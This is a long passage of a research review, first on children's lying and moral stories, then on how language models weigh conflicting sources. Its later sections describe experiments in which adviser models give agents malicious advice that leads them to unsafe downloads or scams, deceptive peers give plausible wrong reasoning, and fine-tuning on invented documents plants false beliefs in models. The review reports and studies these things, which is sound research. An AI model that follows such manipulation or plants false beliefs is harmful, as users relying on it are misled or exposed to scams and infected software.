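Parents and teachers often use stories to try to motivate children to be honest. Lee and colleagues read each child one of four stories after the minute alone and before asking about the toy. In "Pinocchio", the liar's nose grows. In "The Boy Who Cried Wolf", a wolf eats the liar. In "George Washington and the Cherry Tree", George admits to his father that he cut down the tree, and his father praises him for telling the truth. "The Tortoise and the Hare", which has nothing to do with lying, was the control.

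Lee and colleagues expected all three moral stories to reduce lying, but only "George Washington" did. The odds of confessing were 3.13 times as high after it as after the control story (95% confidence interval 1.42 to 6.92). They describe these children as "more than three times less likely to lie", which overstates the effect because it treats odds as probabilities. They also report that lying fell by about 18%. A later paper reports that 50% confessed after the story, compared with roughly 30% in the control group, so about half the children who had peeked still lied right after hearing George praised for confessing.

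George's story might have worked for many reasons besides the praise. For example, George, like the children, did something wrong and was then asked about it, whereas the boy in the wolf story raised false alarms. Lee and colleagues therefore read 60 more children a version in which George denies cutting down the tree, and his father finds out, takes away his axe and tells him how disappointed he is. Children who heard this version no longer confessed significantly more often than those who heard the control story.

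This supports the idea that praise for honesty matters, but the test may be flawed. In the original condition, the experimenter told the children, "I want you to be like George Washington in the story." Lee and colleagues report that they changed only the story. If the request stayed the same, the experimenter asked children who heard the changed story to be like a boy who had lied. Lee and colleagues also compared each version with the control story but report no comparison between the two versions.

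Sai, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Stories Can Promote Honesty in Chinese Young Children*, avoided the first problem by not asking children to imitate anyone. They used Chinese stories with five- and six-year-olds. In one, Guo Moruo admits picking his uncle's flowers and his uncle praises him. In another, Sima Guang falsely tells his father that he has found an easier way to peel walnuts, and his father punishes him. The control story was about practising swordsmanship. In a second study, the experimenter added an appeal, saying she would be happy if the child told the truth. The table covers only children who had peeked.

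| What the child heard before the question | Confessed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated story | 3 of 36 | 8% |
| Story in which a liar is punished | 5 of 36 | 14% |
| Story in which honesty is praised | 13 of 36 | 36% |
| Appeal without a story | 5 of 35 | 14% |
| Appeal and story in which honesty is praised | 13 of 35 | 37% |

Sai and colleagues compared the two moral stories directly, and the one with praise led to significantly more confessions. However, Sima Guang lies to take credit for something, while Guo Moruo admits a misdeed, so only the second story shows children what to do in the position these children were in. The rewritten "George Washington" is a better control in this respect, and it also failed, so the two experiments together are more convincing than either alone.

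Liang, Wang and Zhou (2025), in *The Influence of Different Types of Moral Stories on Honest Behaviour*, tested the "George Washington" story with Chinese schoolchildren aged seven to eleven and reported that 79% behaved honestly, compared with 43% after the control story. These figures count children who never peeked at the toy as honest, even though they had resisted it before they heard any story. If more of those children happened to be in the "George Washington" group, the story would seem more effective than it was. The control group's figure is also 28%, not 43%, when the paper compares it with the group who heard about the boy who cried wolf.

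Such stories don't always work. Sai and colleagues describe a Romanian study of three- to six-year-olds in which neither kind of story increased confessions, and one from Singapore in which a story with praise worked at three and four but not at five and six. In another study, such stories worked only if the experimenter encouraged children to be like the hero, which doesn't fit the Chinese result. A story in which someone is praised for confessing probably makes some children confess, but nobody has established which details determine how many.

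### Promises, appeals and punishment

Asking for a promise is even quicker than telling a story. In the 2002 experiments, children who promised to tell the truth lied significantly less about peeking. In Lee and colleagues' story experiment, every child said just before the crucial question that they would tell the truth, but most of the children in the control group who had peeked then lied. The wording or seriousness of the promise may therefore matter.

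Appeals to honesty have had mixed results. In 2015, Talwar, Cindy Arruda and Sarah Yachison tested 372 children aged four to eight. Some heard that the experimenter would be happy if they told the truth, some that they would be happy with themselves, and some heard no appeal. The experimenter led some of the children to expect punishment for peeking. Overall, children told the truth more often when they heard it would please the experimenter than when they heard no appeal. Telling children they would be happy with themselves worked better when they didn't expect punishment. About 40% still lied in the most successful condition, according to PsyPost. In Sai and colleagues' second study, telling children that the truth would make the experimenter happy did little by itself and didn't increase the story's effect.

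It isn't surprising that the threat of punishment gets in the way. Suppose that peeking brings a punishment of size *m*, that lying about it adds *l*, and that the child thinks an adult will find out with probability *q*. Confessing costs her *m*, and lying costs her *q*(*m* + *l*) on average. Lying is the cheaper choice whenever

*q* < *m*/(*m* + *l*)

If the adult punishes the lie as severely as the misdeed, a child is better off lying as long as the chance of being caught is below 50%. Doubling only the punishment for the misdeed raises that threshold to 67%, which makes lying more attractive. Halving the punishment for children who own up lowers it to 25%, and if confessing brings only praise, a child is never better off lying. Four-year-olds don't calculate this, but they may well have noticed what happens to children who own up. Similarly, Sai and colleagues suggest that the punishment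 stories may have failed because the children were worried about getting into trouble for peeking.

In a study published in 2011, Talwar and Lee gave the peeking test to 84 three- and four-year-olds at two West African schools, one that punished children harshly and one that didn't. Most of the children at both schools peeked. Most of the peekers at the punitive school lied about it, and significantly fewer did at the other school. The children at the punitive school were also better at keeping up the lie when the experimenter asked further questions.

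Talwar and Lee didn't assign children to the schools, so the families may have differed in other ways, such as how strict the parents were at home. But fear of confessing is hard to accept as the only explanation for the second result, because frightened children would deny more, not necessarily better. Children who often have reason to hide things presumably get more practice at lying, as the children in the treat game did.

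Lee and colleagues say parents nevertheless tend to punish deception more than they reward honesty. But the works they cite appear to be mainly economic experiments on how people reward and punish one another, which are weak evidence about parents. The home recordings described earlier suggest that parents seldom address their children's lies at all.

How adults behave may also affect whether children lie. In *Follow the liar*, an adult lied to half of the children before the peeking game. School-age children who had been lied to were more likely to peek and to lie about it. *Interpretive Diversity Understanding, Parental Practices, and Contextual Factors* studied 196 children aged nine to eleven and found that those with rejecting parents were more likely to lie. That could mean that rejection encourages lying, or that parents lose patience with children who lie a lot.

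### How far the effects reach

In the story experiments, only minutes passed between the story and the adult's question about peeking. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only this immediate effect. It may not last, since even Gao and colleagues' four weeks of lessons had no detectable effect on polite lies six months later.

Peeking at a toy is also a very small offence. Confessing to it causes the child some embarrassment, and a rule that works for this may not work when she has broken a window or hurt her brother. Sai and colleagues mention two Canadian studies that offer a little evidence of transfer. In these, stories about confession made children more truthful about what someone else had done wrong. But the children were still answering an adult's question about a broken rule, shortly after a story about answering such questions truthfully.

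Lee and colleagues suggest that "George Washington" works partly because young children want to please adults, and George's father is pleased. A child who confesses for this reason has learned what the adult wants to hear, and the same wish to please would lead her to lie when an adult gives her a disappointing present. Researchers could test whether the story teaches children to value honesty for its own sake by reading it to them and then giving them such a present. If it does, they should tell fewer polite lies than before, but if they want approval, they should tell at least as many.

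Economists can measure children's honesty using reports that no one can check, so there is no adult to please. A child draws a ball, reports its colour and gets a prize for reporting red. The experimenter never learns what any one child drew but knows how many red balls to expect. If half the balls are red and 70% of the children report red, about 40% of those who drew another colour must have lied. *On the developmental origin of intrinsic honesty* (2020) used this method with children as young as three. It cites earlier studies in which older children and adolescents, like adults, behaved as though they disliked lying in itself, even when they could gain by it. Combining this method with an honesty story would be a much stricter test than asking about the toy.

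Such a test would still involve only a child's own gain. In *Collaborative Dishonesty* (Abuova, Tietz and Grueneisen, 2025), six- to eight-year-olds in Kazakhstan played a game in which they could cheat either for themselves alone or for themselves and a partner. They cheated more when the partner benefited too. A child whose partner also benefits may feel an obligation to her partner as well as to the truth. The George Washington story offers her little guidance, because Washington had only himself to protect.

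## Testing whether a language model weighs its sources

Many language models now search the web, read documents or exchange messages with other models before they answer, and these sources often conflict. Researchers have begun to test how models handle such conflicts, in some cases by adapting the experiments on children. Models are easy to test because they can rate the same claim thousands of times, and because each conversation starts afresh, so a researcher can run one model through every condition without one affecting another. However, the training data may well have included descriptions of the naming experiments, so a good test uses people and places that can't have appeared in it.

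### Two forecasters in an invented village

The closest match to the two-informant experiment is in Guan's *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026). Six models read about Harrow, a fictional village where two men, Oren and Teo, predict each week what the river will do. A twenty-week log shows each prediction next to the outcome. One man was right 18 times and the other 10 times, and Guan varied which name had the better record. Each model then reads a new claim, endorsed by one of the men or by nobody, and rates from 0 to 100 how likely it is to be true. Guan also asks which man the model would consult and how often each was right. These three measures correspond, in order, to the endorse question, the ask question and the memory checks in the experiments with children.

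A simple rule gives the gap we should expect between the model's ratings for the two men. Suppose that before reading the log, the model considers every level of accuracy equally likely (a uniform prior). A forecaster who then gets *k* of *n* predictions right has a probability of (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2) of being right next time. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the same rule in *Same Answer, Different Future* to judge how models learn from coin tosses. The rule gives 19/22, or 0.86, for the better forecaster and 11/22, or 0.50, for the other. If a yes-or-no forecast is equally likely to be true or false beforehand, the model's ratings should differ by 36 points.

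The table shows how many points higher the models rated a claim when the better forecaster endorsed it. The last column gives their rating of spiritual claims that nobody endorsed.

| Model | New river forecast | Hidden natural cause | Spiritual cause | Spiritual cause, nobody endorsing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 41.1 | 18.2 | 1.9 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.8 | 22.7 | −0.1 | 4.9 |
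| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8 | 24.5 | 0.3 | 3.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29.2 | 30.3 | 5.8 | 7.0 |
| GPT-5 | 19.3 | 20.2 | 3.5 | 5.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 15.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 | 0.3 |

All six models favoured the better forecaster on new river forecasts and chose to consult him at least 96% of the time. For GPT-5 and Llama, the gap between the two men was well below the 36 points the rule predicts. GPT-5 may have miscounted, since its answers for how many forecasts the better man got right averaged 14.25 instead of 18. If it counted the other man's ten correct forecasts accurately, the rule predicts a gap of 19 points, which matches GPT-5's result.

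Li and colleagues' results suggest that miscounting is a common problem. They measured how many new coin tosses it took to outweigh what a model had learned from 64 earlier ones. The number should be 64, but across nine models it ranged from 20 to 53 when the prompt listed the earlier tosses, and from 9 to 151 when it gave only the totals. When the models first wrote out the counts themselves, the range was 58 to 67 with either prompt. So a model that gives too little weight to a track record may have trouble reading the record rather than deciding whom to trust.

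Guan's log also marks which predictions came true, whereas the children had to notice for themselves that a ball is not a shoe. The test therefore shows that models can use a record of a source's accuracy, but not that they would keep such a record themselves.

### How far the record carries

Preschoolers trusted a dog expert about dogs but not about artefacts, whereas they distrusted someone unreliable about dogs on both subjects. Guan tested how far a source's track record carries over to other topics, using eight pairs of explanations for events in Harrow. In one pair, a summer fever either starts in the goat pens or is sent by the spirits of the burial ground.

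Five models used the men's records of forecasting the river to judge their claims about natural causes. GPT-5 and DeepSeek favoured the better forecaster as much on these claims as on claims about the river. That seems too generous, since someone who is good at predicting a river needn't know what makes people ill. But the gap between the two men alone doesn't show whether a model raised its belief in the better forecaster's claims or lowered its belief in the other man's. If the models mostly did the latter, they would resemble the children. A test would compare each man's claims with the same claims when nobody endorsed them.

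The record hardly affected how the models rated spiritual claims, perhaps partly because they found these claims so implausible to begin with. An endorsement by someone who is right 19 times in 22 multiplies the odds of a yes-or-no claim by 19/3. If a model gave the record full weight, this endorsement would raise a claim rated at 5% to 25%, while an endorsement by the other forecaster would leave it at 5%. Sonnet and GPT-5 could have shown a gap of about 20 points between the two forecasters, but Qwen couldn't have shown any because it started at zero.

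Guan then asked the models to answer as lifelong residents of a village where everyone accepts that spirits exist. Starting scores for spiritual claims now ranged from 26 to 63. Haiku, Sonnet and GPT-5 still showed gaps of only 5 to 9 points for these claims, compared with 25 or 26 for natural causes. Qwen's gap rose to 18 points, slightly more than its gap for natural causes, so the low starting point probably explains its earlier result. In this version, each model answered each prompt only once.

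The models' answers also depended on how the better forecaster explained his success. With the same record, the gap on natural causes was 5 to 18 points smaller in every model when he said that a river spirit showed him what would happen than when he said that he read a marked post in the water.

### Well-known sources without a record

People who use a model to search the web rarely give it a log of each site's past accuracy. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek et al., 2026) tests whether models use what they already know about real sources. Its benchmark, Learn2Discern, combines 132 news sites with numerical questions, such as what percentage of Americans viewed God as a judge in 1973. The model first gives its own answer, then sees a prompt attributing another figure to one of the sites, and answers again. The attributed figure is the true one multiplied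 by a third, a half, one, two or three, so claims attributed to reliable and unreliable sites are equally accurate.

Suppose the right answer is 40, the model's answer is 50, and the prompt includes a site's answer of 80. If the model changes its answer to 65, its update is 15. Accepting the site's figure would have increased its error from 10 to 40, an improvement of 10 − 40 = −30, so a discerning model would hardly have changed its answer. Ashkinaze and colleagues ran nearly 670,000 trials of this kind with 13 models.

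| Measure | What it compares | Value with no discernment | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source discernment | Rank correlation of the update with the site's reliability | 0 | 0.02 to 0.06 |
| Reliability propensity | How often the model updates more for the more reliable of two sites making the same claim | 50% | 51% to 52% |
| Truth discernment | Rank correlation of the update with the improvement on offer | 0 | −0.25 to 0.22 |
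| Correct defence | How often the model keeps a right answer when a site contradicts it | – | 53% to 92% |

The models barely distinguished between reliable and unreliable sites. Their updates correlated weakly with a site's popularity (0.07) and even more weakly with its reliability (0.03). Larger and newer models were better at judging claims and defending right answers, but not at judging sources. GPT-5 had the best truth discernment, but its source discernment was only 0.03.

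Source discernment is a noisy measure because it pools questions in very different units. A small change to a country's population is a far bigger number than a large change to a percentage, and this noise pulls the correlation towards zero. Reliability propensity avoids the problem by comparing answers to the same question, but it counts a tie as half a success, and ties may be common because models often don't update at all. Even if half the comparisons were ties, a score of 52% would mean that the model moved further for the more reliable site in only 54% of the rest, so the main finding looks sound.

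Ashkinaze and colleagues also had models rate each site's reliability from 0 to 1 before answering again, with instructions to update more for reliable sites. The ratings were somewhat accurate, correlating at 0.41 with the sites' actual scores. Updates correlated at 0.46 with the models' own ratings but only at 0.09 with the actual scores. The 0.46 may overstate how much the ratings influenced the updates, because a model that has already seen an absurd figure from a site may rate the site low for that reason.

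This prompt improved source discernment. A prompt that described the task as Bayesian updating did too, but it also led models to change their minds too much and abandon right answers. Asking the model to check whether its first answer was right helped it keep right answers, and asking it to reason step by step improved two of the measures related to truth. Telling two of the models that a web search had confirmed the site's statement made no clear difference, so they weren't simply dismissing the claims as hearsay from the user.

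### Using a record and knowing a reputation

Both experiments tested GPT-5, which clearly preferred the forecaster with the better record but barely distinguished between good and bad news sites. These results are compatible because in Harrow the prompt includes the evidence about each man, while for a news site the model has to recall the site's reputation and apply it without being asked. The improvement from the rating prompt suggests that models often have this knowledge but don't use it on their own.

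Other differences between the experiments may matter too. A model has no information about Harrow's river except the log and the forecast, whereas it has its own answer to the survey question. A news site's general reputation is also weak evidence of whether it has the right figure for God as a judge in 1973. A more informative test would use the same questions and sites twice, once with an invented track record for each site and once without. If models favored the more reliable sites only when the records were included, that would be strong evidence that they use records but not reputations.

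But some models make little use of a source's accuracy even when the prompt states it. Ravikiran and Vohra (2026), in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, first asked four models multiple-choice questions neutrally. They then repeated each question with a statement that a source had chosen a particular wrong option. The table shows how often a model that had been right switched to that option, by the source's stated accuracy.

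| Model | Source right 20% of the time | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 2.1% | 20.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 1.3% | 8.8% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.4% | 7.0% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.3% | 28.2% | 25.9% |

Claude and Gemma responded to the number, but Qwen followed a poor source as often as a good one. GPT-5.4's small response is harder to judge, because a model that is sure of its answer should keep it whatever the source. The models had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning, which may have made them seem less careful than they usually are. Labels also had a strong effect. On average, the models changed 41% of their right answers when "a subject expert" had chosen the wrong option, compared with 12.5% when "most people" had.

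Repetition can also mislead models. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) describes work by Schuster and colleagues in which models preferred claims from institutions to those from individuals and social media, until the less credible source's claim appeared several times. By contrast, in the cartoon experiment with talking circles, hearing one circle repeat itself did not sway four-year-olds.

### Noticing a flaw without acting on it

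A model can also judge a source by whether its evidence makes sense. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, gave six models a workplace discussion in which four sources disagreed about a number. One source sometimes backed its estimate with impossible statistics. In an example about customer retention, it reported a 95% confidence interval of 74.97% to 75.03% from a sample of 2,400. That interval is 0.06 percentage points wide, but a sample of that size would give one about 3.5 points wide.

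When this source disagreed with all the others, impossible statistics added about 74% as much influence as valid ones did. Yet when the models reviewed the same claim alone, they often identified the exact flaw. (They criticised valid claims too, so Pradhan and Goley counted only answers that named the specific error.)

The results behind this average differ greatly between the three scenarios. The table shows them for Claude Opus 4.5. The last three columns give the source's share of the total influence on the model's estimate, averaged over different patterns of agreement. If all four sources counted equally, each would have a 25% share.

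| Scenario | Named the flaw when it saw the claim alone | Sound method, no statistics | Valid statistics | Impossible statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer retention | 100% | 60% | 72% | 60% |
| Public health | 96% | 74% | 75% | 84% |
| Marketing | 15% | 66% | 77% | 80% |

In the retention scenario, the source with the impossible interval had no more influence than one with no statistics, which is how a careful reader should treat it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 showed almost the same pattern. In the marketing scenario, Opus usually couldn't spot the flaw, so it had little reason to discount the claim. The clearest failure was in the public health scenario. Opus recognised that a correlation of 0.97 was too high for the data when it saw the claim alone, but the same claim had more influence than a valid one when it appeared among other sources. Similarly, many three-year-olds knew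 which speaker had been better but did not use this knowledge when choosing whom to believe.

Pradhan and Goley's figures are somewhat more encouraging than their conclusion that warnings only make models sceptical of everything. Their index is 0 if the model's estimate matches the other sources and 1 if it matches the dissenting one. Before any warning, Opus scored 0.67 for impossible statistics and 0.68 for valid ones. With a checklist of the exact errors to look for, it scored 0.28 and 0.50. It trusted valid statistics less, but it now distinguished them from impossible ones. Normally, though, nobody would have such a checklist in advance.

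Failing to act on a doubt can cause harm when the model is an agent, which carries out a task itself instead of just answering a question. *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra, on 24 tasks. The agent had to find a safe download among infected websites, pick the best offer among online listings that included a scam, or choose a code change that fixed a security flaw. Another model, GPT-5, had the right answer and gave either helpful or malicious advice, but the agent wasn't told which.

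Without advice, the agents solved about 71% of the tasks. Malicious advice reduced this by 41 percentage points on average, and models that did well alone were not reliably better at resisting it. Yet when asked to rate the advised action from −1 (harmful) to 1 (ideal), the agents gave malicious advice an average of −0.47 and helpful advice 0.54. Robinson and colleagues conclude that the agents could evaluate the advice but trusted the adviser anyway.

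They tried two remedies. The first was a warning that the advice might be manipulative. The second, which they call a vigilance harness, asks the model in separate conversations what the adviser recommends, how good that action is, and what the model would do by itself. A formula then chooses between the recommended action and the model's own. The success rates below are calculated from the average changes they report.

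| Safeguard | Malicious advice | Helpful advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 91% |
| Warning | 49% | 76% |
| Vigilance harness | 67% | 74% |

With the harness, agents did about as well as if they had ignored all advice. This follows from how the harness calculates trust. Trust in the adviser starts at 0.5 and becomes 0.5 + 0.25*v*² after one piece of advice with a positive rating *v*. The agent follows the adviser only if this number is higher than the rate at which the agent expects to succeed on its own. If that rate is 0.7, *v* has to be above 0.89, far higher than the average of 0.54 for helpful advice. The shopping and coding tasks involve a single decision, so the harness protects the agent in them mainly by overruling the adviser. Trust can build up over several steps only in the website task.

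### Motive as well as accuracy

The agents in these tasks had to infer the adviser's motive from the advice. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues, 2026) stated the motive directly. It tested small models on multiple-choice questions with hints such as "My dog thinks the answer is (B)". A hint from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you" still raised the odds of the suggested answer by about 55% on average in both models tested. When a professor said the answer was *not* B, however, the models became less likely to choose it. Three-year-olds likewise could use "that's not true" when deciding what to believe, but could not use "he's a liar".

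These models were also poor at using stated accuracy. On a question with four options, a hint from a source that is right 95% of the time should make the odds of the suggested answer 361 times as high as a hint from one that is right 5% of the time. The actual ratios were about 4.3 for Qwen and 1.5 for Gemma. Even a hint from a source with a stated accuracy of zero led to the suggested answer being chosen more often. Both models have only around two billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and Guo and colleagues leave open whether much larger models behave the same way.

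There is some evidence that they do better. *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* (2026) uses the game Werewolf, in which some players are secretly wolves and try to make the others suspect innocent people. In a preliminary test, six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6, discounted accusations made by wolves and became more suspicious of the accusers. An accusation from a player they already distrusted made them suspect the accused less. But everyone who plays Werewolf expects lies, just as the children did in the games that made deception obvious. Robinson and colleagues report that Wu and colleagues (2025) found that models took speakers' incentives into account in simple experiments but did so less well with realistic online advertising.

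Jhang tested whether newer models, including gpt-6.1-sol, claude-sonnet-5.5 and gemini-3.8-flash, make a simpler distinction, between information presented as fact and hearsay. Each model estimated how likely a statement was to be true before and after reading a new piece of information, which began either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". In 13 of 15 set-ups, the models' estimates moved 2 to 9 percentage points less in the expected direction for hearsay. The newest models in these tests therefore usually notice hearsay, but the results don't show whether they discount it by the right amount or would treat an honest speaker differently from a dishonest one.

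### A short test procedure

A researcher can combine these experiments into one test. The researcher first invents a setting and chooses claims that the model rates between about 20% and 80% when nobody endorses them, so that its ratings can rise or fall. The model then judges the claims under each of the following conditions, in a new conversation each time. The condition with real sources needs its own questions about the real world.

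| Condition | Sign of failure |
|---|---|
| Two informants were right 18 and 10 times out of 20 and now answer a new question of the same kind | The gap is far from 36 points for a claim that starts at 50% |
| The informants answer questions that the model can mark itself, and the prompt gives no marks | The model prefers the better informant only when it sees the marks |
| The prompt names real sources but gives no record | Updates follow popularity, or don't match the model's own ratings of the sources |
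| The better informant talks about an unrelated subject | His advantage is as large as on his own subject |
| An accurate informant gains if the model is wrong | The model trusts him as much as one with no such motive |
| Three informants agree, but two copied the first | The model moves as far as it does for three independent reports |
| A claim contains a flaw that the model can name when it sees the claim alone | The claim has as much influence as a sound one |

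Several controls are necessary:

- Swap the informants' names and the order in which they appear, and keep the wording of each claim the same.
- Give the record both as a list and as totals, and ask the model to count it.
- Include true claims from good sources, because a model that distrusts everyone would otherwise seem vigilant.
- Ask for ratings of the sources in a separate conversation, before the model has seen their claims.
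- Use enough questions. Ashkinaze and colleagues calculate that it takes about 200 to reliably tell a 60% preference from chance.

Some questions should also let the model answer in its own words, since a rating may not match the answer it would give a user. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) tested whether five leading models became less compliant, and more likely to point out a conflict with their existing knowledge, as the evidence looked more credible and the stakes rose. None did so consistently. If a model picks the better source but never mentions the disagreement, the user can't check its choice.

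## Training a language model to weigh its sources

Warnings and checklists can make an existing model more careful with its sources, but someone has to supply them each time. Researchers have also tried to build systems that are careful without them. They can change the text a model learns from, train the model on records of other speakers' answers, or have the finished system give more weight to reliable documents.

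### What ordinary training leaves out

A language model first learns by predicting the next word, or piece of a word, in a huge amount of text. If an article says the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, training makes the model more likely to predict "Paris" after "The Eiffel Tower is in". If a forum post says it is in Rome, training makes "Rome" more likely. Training doesn't check which is true, and the text often doesn't say who wrote it. A child who hears a stranger call a ball a shoe can see both the stranger and the ball, but the model receives only the sentence. *The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark of media literacy, points out that models must therefore tell sources apart mainly by superficial features of style.

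Ordinary training may still teach a model something about truth. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025), a small model trained on artificial text first memorised facts and then developed an internal signal for whether a statement was true. This signal can help the model predict text, because a text that contains one false statement is more likely to contain another. But the model may then use the signal to add more false statements to a text that already contains some.

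### Tags that predict which claims are useful

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model could learn which of two sources to believe without being told. They fine-tuned Pythia, an already trained model with 2.8 billion parameters, which means they trained it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples.

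The researchers gave famous people random aliases and wrote a definition for many of them, such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra". Here "xyz" is the alias and "qwerty" is a tag, one of two random strings that each stand for a source. Separate documents contained questions and answers about the aliases, such as "What did xyz do? Queen". These answers always agreed with the definitions that had one tag and never with those that had the other. For example, a definition with the second tag might identify "abc" as Socrates, while every answer about abc contradicted this.

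The first tag therefore marked definitions that helped the model predict the answers, and the second marked definitions that didn't. In a second stage, the researchers trained the model on definitions of new aliases, each with one of the two tags, but no questions. When they then asked about the new aliases, the model answered better if the definition had carried the first tag. Favouring that tag couldn't have improved the model's predictions during the second stage, so the first stage must have changed how it learned. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this implicit meta-learning, because the model learned how to learn without training designed for that purpose.

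They describe the effect as "small but significant". It was larger when they asked directly for the name behind an alias, and it disappeared when the tags no longer predicted which definitions were right. When the tags were right 95% of the time, the model relied on them too much, absorbing false definitions with the reliable tag more than true ones with the unreliable tag.

Part of the explanation may be that each training example pushes the model's parameters in some direction. For the reliable tag, the pushes from a definition and its matching questions were more similar in direction, so learning a new definition also moved the model towards the right answers. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found evidence for this but don't consider the explanation complete.

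Nobody labelled either source as reliable, but the model had a lot of evidence to check them against. Each tag appeared with about 1,000 people, and the model trained on five questions about each person, or about 5,000 answers per tag. A four-year-old in the naming experiments needs only about four familiar objects. The two cases are still similar in substance, because neither learner gets corrections and both judge a source by whether its claims fit other evidence.

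However, a child can usually say which speaker was wrong. Krasheninnikov and colleagues applied a simple classifier to the model's internal activity as it answered questions, but the classifier couldn't identify which tag an alias's definition had carried. The model seems to have learned less from the unreliable source without keeping track of which source each definition came from.

On questions about names, the model did better with definitions under a tag it had never seen than with definitions under the reliable tag. This resembles the behavior of the three-year-olds who avoided an inaccurate speaker but didn't prefer an accurate one to a neutral one. The resemblance is probably a coincidence, since the model did better with the reliable tag when the researchers combined the two stages.

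The experiments used only artificial data and rewarded agreement with the rest of the training text, which isn't the same as truth. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that a widespread conspiracy theory could make the sources that repeat it look reliable.

### Web addresses and warnings

A real web page's address already marks its source. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) put each page's address in front of its text during training. This helped the model distinguish, for example, a meme about Tim Cook from a biography of him, and users could later steer the model by putting an address in the prompt. Replacing the addresses with meaningless codes showed that the addresses helped mainly by grouping documents from the same source.

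*URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) reports that a model trained with web addresses on 60 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) did as well on later tests as one trained normally on 100 billion. Adding quality scores or topic labels instead did not noticeably change the speed of training.

This method needs no labels. It resembles how Pasquini and colleagues kept each woman in the same seat and referred to her by the colour of her shirt. A learner can't keep a record of a speaker without knowing which claims came from that speaker. The children went on to use that record, but these results cover only how fast models learn and how to steer them, not whether they believe accurate sites more.

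Telling a model that a document is false doesn't reliably keep the model from believing it. *Believe It or Not* (2025) planted false beliefs in models by fine-tuning them on invented documents. Some documents began with a notice that someone had inserted them to make the model believe something false. The notice weakened belief in outrageous claims but had little or no effect on more plausible ones, even though the models easily spotted it when asked whether the documents were trustworthy. Preschoolers, too, can remember a claim from a speaker they know to be unreliable, though remembering it doesn't mean they believe it.

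Krasheninnikov and colleagues tried something similar without the first stage of training, using the words "is" and "is not" as tags. The model learned the "is" definitions better than the "is not" definitions when tested on names, but not when tested on facts such as where the person had lived. A mark of unreliability may work better after a model has seen many marked claims turn out to be useless.

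### Recasting claims as things people said

Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI programme would change the training text more thoroughly. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes turning a sentence X from an article into "source S asserted X", with details such as the author and date. The new statement is true even if X is false. The system would keep the plain form, "X", for direct measurements, proofs, results of computations, and hypotheses whose truth it has to estimate.

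Whenever a source asserts X, the system must include "X is true" among the possible explanations. It can also include others, such as that the author was selling something or had copied another article. Training then favours the explanations that best account for everything the sources have said.

An example with invented numbers shows what this could achieve. Suppose X is as likely to be true as false, and two websites both assert it. On its own, each site would assert X 80% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false. If the sites wrote independently, the odds that X is true are 16 to 1, a probability of 94%. If the second site copied the first, the odds are only 4 to 1, or 80%. If there is an even chance it copied, they are 6 to 1, or 86%. A model trained on the sentences without their sources gets the same data in all three cases, X stated twice.

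This has the same mathematical structure as Shafto and colleagues' model of knowledge and helpfulness, but so far the resemblance is between two theories. Bengio and colleagues list what the conversion of text must achieve but give no finished algorithm for it.

They also acknowledge that, outside mathematics and science, nearly all text would become "someone said", so the system would rarely see a plain statement of fact and might not learn what one means. They expect the required "X is true" explanations to solve this, because a single fact can account for what many sources say, but they present this as an assumption that still needs testing.

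Nobody would have to label individual claims as true or false, but the system needs direct observations to give "true" its meaning. Bengio and colleagues require that no one has selected those observations to mislead it.

### Learning from a record of past answers

A model can also learn to judge sources from a record in its prompt. In Guan's village, the log showed which forecasts had come true. *Epistemic Context Learning* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) instead gave models earlier questions and the answers that other models, called peers, had given, without marking which answers were right. The models then had to answer a new question after seeing the peers' answers to it.

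Zhou and colleagues first tried ordinary reinforcement learning, rewarding a model for correct final answers. The model had two peers, one always right and one always wrong, and a record of five earlier questions. When it could read the peers' reasoning, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 86.5% on both a mathematics test and a programming test. They then switched the peers' roles on the new question, so that the peer with the perfect record was wrong. A model that relied on the record should have done much worse, but this one scored 81% in mathematics and 89% in programming. It had learned to judge the new answers and mostly ignored the record.

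Epistemic Context Learning splits the task into two steps. In the first, the model sees only the record and writes a profile of the peers. In the second, it sees the profile, the new question and the new answers, but not the record. Because the profile is already written, a persuasive new argument can't influence it. In the full version, the model must also name the most reliable peer in the first step, and it earns an extra reward if it is right.

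On the mathematics test, accuracy rose from 86.5% with one step to 94.6% with two, and to 100% with two steps and the extra reward. Adding that reward to the one-step version reduced accuracy to 75.7%, because the model learned to pick the peer using clues in the new answers.

The best-known result comes from harder tests with four peers. In the deceptive version, one peer was always right and the other three gave wrong answers with plausible reasoning. In the honest version, the peers were four different models that all tried to answer correctly. The table compares a 4-billion-parameter model, which wrote profiles, with a 30-billion-parameter model, which saw the new answers but no record. MMLU-Pro covers many academic subjects, and GPQA consists of difficult science questions.

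| Test and peers | Answers only: 4B with profiles | Answers only: 30B without record | Reasoning shown: 4B with profiles | Reasoning shown: 30B without record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, deceptive | 82.2% | 75.6% | 90.0% | 81.1% |
| GPQA, deceptive | 67.5% | 70.0% | 70.0% | 65.0% |
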